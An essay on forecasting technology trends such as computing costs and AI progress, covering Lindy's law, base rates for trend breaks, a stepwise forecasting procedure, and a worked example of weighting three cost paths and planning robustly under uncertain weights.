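Forecasters disagree about what to assume when they do not know why a trend has lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential trend ends, but argues that this does not show when it will end. Official forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power and the fall in birth rates would level off, and both continued. The essay argues that the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend. When that is not possible, it recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has.

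The law follows from assuming that an observer meets the trend at a random point in its life. A trend that has lasted t years will last at least s more only if the observer arrived in the first t/(t + s) of its life, so

chance of lasting s more years = t/(t + s)

If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, then t = 7 years, and the trend has a 22 percent chance of ending within two years.

Commenters in a 2026 forum thread, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, object that extrapolation without a causal explanation is "mysticism". One quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who said that people who offer a trend without explaining it are saying "a wizard did it". In an example from the thread, a driver has covered 100 metres and is ten metres from a wall, but Lindy's law would predict another 100 metres. The example misapplies the law, which is meant for forecasters who don't know of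 any obstacle ahead.

A better objection is that Lindy's law needs a starting date, and the data alone do not determine it. If the present trend in computing costs began in 1945, the law gives it an 80 percent chance of lasting another 20 years. If the slower decline since the mid-2010s is a new trend, its chance is about 35 percent. Choosing between those dates requires some understanding of what changed.

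Farmer's work on sunspots is the best argument that good forecasts do not always need a causal account. Physicists know a great deal about the sun, but he says that forecasters predict the strength of the next sunspot cycle with a simple model fitted to centuries of daily counts. However, the sun has repeated its cycle many times, whereas computing has changed technologies only a few times.

A causal argument should change a forecast when it supplies a date or a ceiling. The claim that all trends end supplies neither. One commenter's calculation does supply a ceiling. It puts Anthropic's revenue at $30 billion after 300-fold growth in three years, and the world economy at $111 trillion. At that rate, revenue would exceed world output in a little over four years, so growth has to slow before then, whatever the reason. The calculation can't be used to predict how good the company's models will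 be.

Astral Codex Ten puts the burden of proof on people who expect a trend to stop. That may be fair in a debate, but a planner needs to estimate the probability of a slowdown even if no sceptic has explained how one would happen.

### How far ahead can the data reach?

A common rule is that a forecast should reach no further ahead than its data reach back. R-bloggers' *Time horizon in forecasting and rules of thumb* (2011) discusses a stricter version, which requires two years of data for every year of forecast, and expresses doubt that any ratio could suit every series.

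Farmer and Lafond's error formula supports that doubt. With m past changes and independent shocks, having to estimate the drift multiplies the standard deviation of a forecast h years ahead by

√(1 + h/m)

This factor is 1.22 when the horizon is half as long as the record, 1.41 when they are equal and 1.73 when the horizon is twice as long, with no sudden jump at equality. Volatility affects the forecast range far more. A ten-year forecast for DNA sequencing from 12 past changes obeys the rule, yet its 95 percent range extends by a factor of about 2,500 either way. The range for a 50-year forecast for transistors from 37 past changes extends by a factor of only about 200, even though that forecast breaks the rule.

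That comparison assumes that the trend never breaks, which is hard to believe over 50 years. The risk of a break is the better reason for the rule. By Lindy's law, the chance that the trend will have changed is one in three for a forecast that looks ahead by half the length of the record, and one in two for a forecast that looks ahead by its full length. The rule is therefore a useful warning, but forecasters who need to look further ahead can still do so with wider ranges.

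Armstrong and colleagues suggest two other remedies when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record: damping the trend, which means shrinking it towards zero as the horizon lengthens, and averaging it with the trends of similar cases. Their only measured evidence for this situation comes from a study of new medicines, in which averaging in the sales growth of similar products reduced errors by 43 percent in first-year forecasts based on 13 weeks of data. The study did not test damping, and its forecasts covered months rather than decades.

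Damping has better support in general. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* tested it on 1,001 series and found that it improved accuracy, especially at long horizons. But a small amount of damping has a large effect on an exponential trend. If a quantity doubles every two years and the forecaster shrinks its logarithmic growth rate by 5 percent each year, starting with the first, the forecast growth over 20 years falls from 1,024-fold to about 68-fold. Total growth can never exceed nine and a half doublings, so the forecaster has assumed a ceiling without evidence of where it is.

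Armstrong and colleagues made an exception to damping for Moore's law, because its causes seemed likely to persist and damping would discard half a century of evidence. They published this in 2015, around the time the fall in computing costs was slowing. Their general principle still seems right, but a forecaster who followed the exception would have needed to allow for a break in the trend.

### Estimating the chance of a break

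The obvious way to set an allowance for a trend breaking is to count how often past trends broke. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* did this for sudden jumps in 38 trends. Twenty had a substantial jump, meaning at least ten years of progress at once, and 15 had a large one, meaning at least 100 years.

Those proportions, 53 and 39 percent, are much too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends that already looked likely to contain jumps. It describes the result as a loose upper bound. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the 88 substantial jumps came from 63 events, and two measures of Royal Navy ship size supplied 17 of the jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure.

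*A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that 32 percent of technologies have a big discontinuity, but a comment under the post shows how easily that estimate can change. The commenter found that AI Impacts had investigated seven of the clear cases on the post's list and confirmed three, or about 43 percent. But the categories ranged from robotics to condoms, and a broad category contains many technologies that never had a discontinuity, so the rate for a single technology could be far lower. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only seven cases. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the 95 percent range is about 16 to 76 percent.

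Sudden jumps are in any case the wrong kind of break for a planner worried about a stall. Nordhaus's record of computing costs is more relevant. It has six periods since 1945, mostly decades, and so five points at which the rate of decline could change. The answer depends on what counts as a break:

| Definition of a break | Cases | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The rate changes by a factor of more than 1.5, either way | 2 of 5 | 64% |
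| The rate slows by a factor of more than 1.5 | 1 of 5 | 36% |
| Costs stop falling for a decade | 0 of 6 | 22%, by Laplace's rule |

*Arithmetic from Nordhaus's estimates, treating decades as independent.*

By the same rule, the chance that costs stay flat for both decades is about 3 percent. All these estimates rest on a few decades from one series. Including the years from 1850 to 1945, when costs hardly fell, would make a flat decade seem more likely than not. A reference class of clock speed, disk density and other trends famous for slowing would put the chance of a slowdown near 100 percent, because those trends were chosen because they slowed.

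The same problem affects estimates of how long a new approach will take to arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that advanced AI could be close even if it requires a new paradigm, because the wait depends largely on how new the paradigm has to be. The essay lists six landmarks on the way to current language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. They arrived about 14 years apart on average, but less than five years apart since 2010. The recent ones are probably smaller advances, so a forecaster has to decide how big an advance is needed before choosing a rate.

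It helps to define the break and the class before counting. If two or three reasonable classes give different rates, the forecaster can publish a forecast for each.

### A forecasting procedure

1. Fix a functional measure, including its unit, the numerical precision and the price basis. "Computing per dollar" is too vague. "16-bit operations per second per 2026 dollar, for machines on sale to the public" leaves little to argue about later.
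2. Choose the data, the starting date and the formula before looking at the forecast they produce. Armstrong and colleagues cite a model of fertility that predicted a rise from five years of data and a fall from 30, so an analyst who tries both can pick the preferred answer.
3. Set the error bars from tested forecast errors, such as those in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, and not from how closely the line fits past data.
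4. Add a chance of a structural break. The widest of Farmer and Lafond's ranges probably include some breaks already, so a forecaster who adds breaks separately should start from a narrower range.
5. Check limits and inputs. Ten more doublings of energy efficiency would go beyond the central estimate for ordinary silicon chips, which leaves about eight after Nvidia's H100. If the trend also needs spending to grow 20 percent a year for 20 years, spending has to rise 38-fold, and somebody has to be able to pay for it.
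6. Write down which observations would change the forecast, and by how much.
7. Score the forecast later. A simple method is to take the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecaster who gave it 70 percent scores −0.36, and one who gave it 5 percent scores −3.0. Someone who called it impossible scores minus infinity, which is a good reason to leave some probability for a stall.

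A single 20-year forecast says little about anyone's skill, so it makes sense to score interim forecasts and forecasts for other technologies too.

### A 20-year example

Suppose that a forecaster expects computing per dollar to follow one of three paths. The weights are illustrative.

| Path | Weight | Gain in 20 years | Future cost of a task that costs $10 million today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 70% | 1,024-fold | About $9,800 |
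| Doubling every four years | 25% | 32-fold | About $312,500 |
| Stall | 5% | None (a factor of 1) | $10 million |

There are two common ways to average the gains:

arithmetic mean = 0.70 × 1,024 + 0.25 × 32 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 725

geometric mean = 2^(0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 0) = 2^8.25 ≈ 304

The arithmetic mean, 725, averages the gains themselves, and the geometric mean, 304, averages the number of doublings. Neither is the outcome on any of the three paths, and the median is 1,024. Someone told only "about 700-fold" can't tell that the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of 32-fold or less.

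The arithmetic mean suits a laboratory that will spend a fixed sum in 20 years and values computing in proportion to the amount it gets. The geometric mean is better if each doubling is worth about as much to the laboratory as the last. For a project that becomes possible only after a 100-fold gain, the relevant figure is the probability of reaching that level, which is 70 percent. If a commitment has to hold 95 times out of 100, the planner can count on a gain of at most 32-fold.

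For a buyer who must complete the $10 million task whatever it costs, the relevant number is the average cost:

0.70 × $9,800 + 0.25 × $312,500 + 0.05 × $10 million ≈ $585,000

The average cost is $585,000, one-seventeenth of today's $10 million. Dividing $10 million by the average gain of 725 would give about $14,000, which is too low by a factor of 42, because the average cost does not equal today's cost divided by the average gain. The stall accounts for $500,000 of the $585,000. Raising its probability from 5 to 10 percent, and lowering that of the fastest path to match, increases the average cost by 85 percent but lowers the arithmetic mean gain by only 7 percent.

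A real forecast would also allow for random shocks along each path. With the transistor's volatility and independent shocks, the 95 percent range around each path would extend by a factor of about eight in either direction. If all three paths had shocks of that size, the arithmetic mean would rise from 725 to about 1,290, while the geometric mean would stay at 304. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost partly because the mean depends on an estimate of the volatility and the median does not. In their model, uncertainty about the drift eventually makes the mean cost rise without limit. With the transistor's drift and volatility but only five past changes, the mean would start to rise after about 41 years, even though the median kept falling.

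New data should change the weights slowly. Suppose computing per dollar grows exactly as the four-year path predicts. With the same volatility, Bayes' rule gives that path a weight of 55 percent after five years and the two-year path 42 percent. After ten years, the weights would be 82 and 17 percent. A forecaster who drops a trend after two disappointing years is therefore probably reacting to noise, unless there is a physical reason for the slowdown.

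### Plans for when the weights are doubtful

Nobody can estimate the chance of a 20-year stall precisely. In robust planning, planners look for an action with acceptable results on every path, then work out how wrong the probabilities assigned to those paths would have to be for the action to be a mistake.

The buyer in the example could pay $200,000 now to redesign the software so the task needs a tenth as much computing. Ignoring interest, the costs would be as follows.

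| Path | Wait and buy | Redesign now |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | $9,800 | $201,000 |
| Doubling every four years | $312,500 | $231,000 |
| Stall | $10 million | $1.2 million |
| Average with the illustrative weights | $585,000 | $258,000 |

The redesign wastes about $191,000 on the most likely path, but it costs less on average and avoids a $10 million bill. If the probability of the four-year path stays at 25 percent, the redesign costs less on average whenever the chance of a stall is above about 1.4 percent, so the buyer does not need to know whether that chance is 3 percent or 10 percent.

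The result depends heavily on which futures are on the list. A buyer who considers only the worst case would find almost any precaution worthwhile if the list included a future in which computing becomes ten times more expensive. Without the stall on the list, the redesign would look like a waste of money. Planners also have to limit what they spend on precautions, because an organisation that protects itself against every imaginable future may have nothing left to spend on computing. If new information is likely to arrive soon, it may be cheaper to pay for a small trial of the redesign and decide on the rest in five years.
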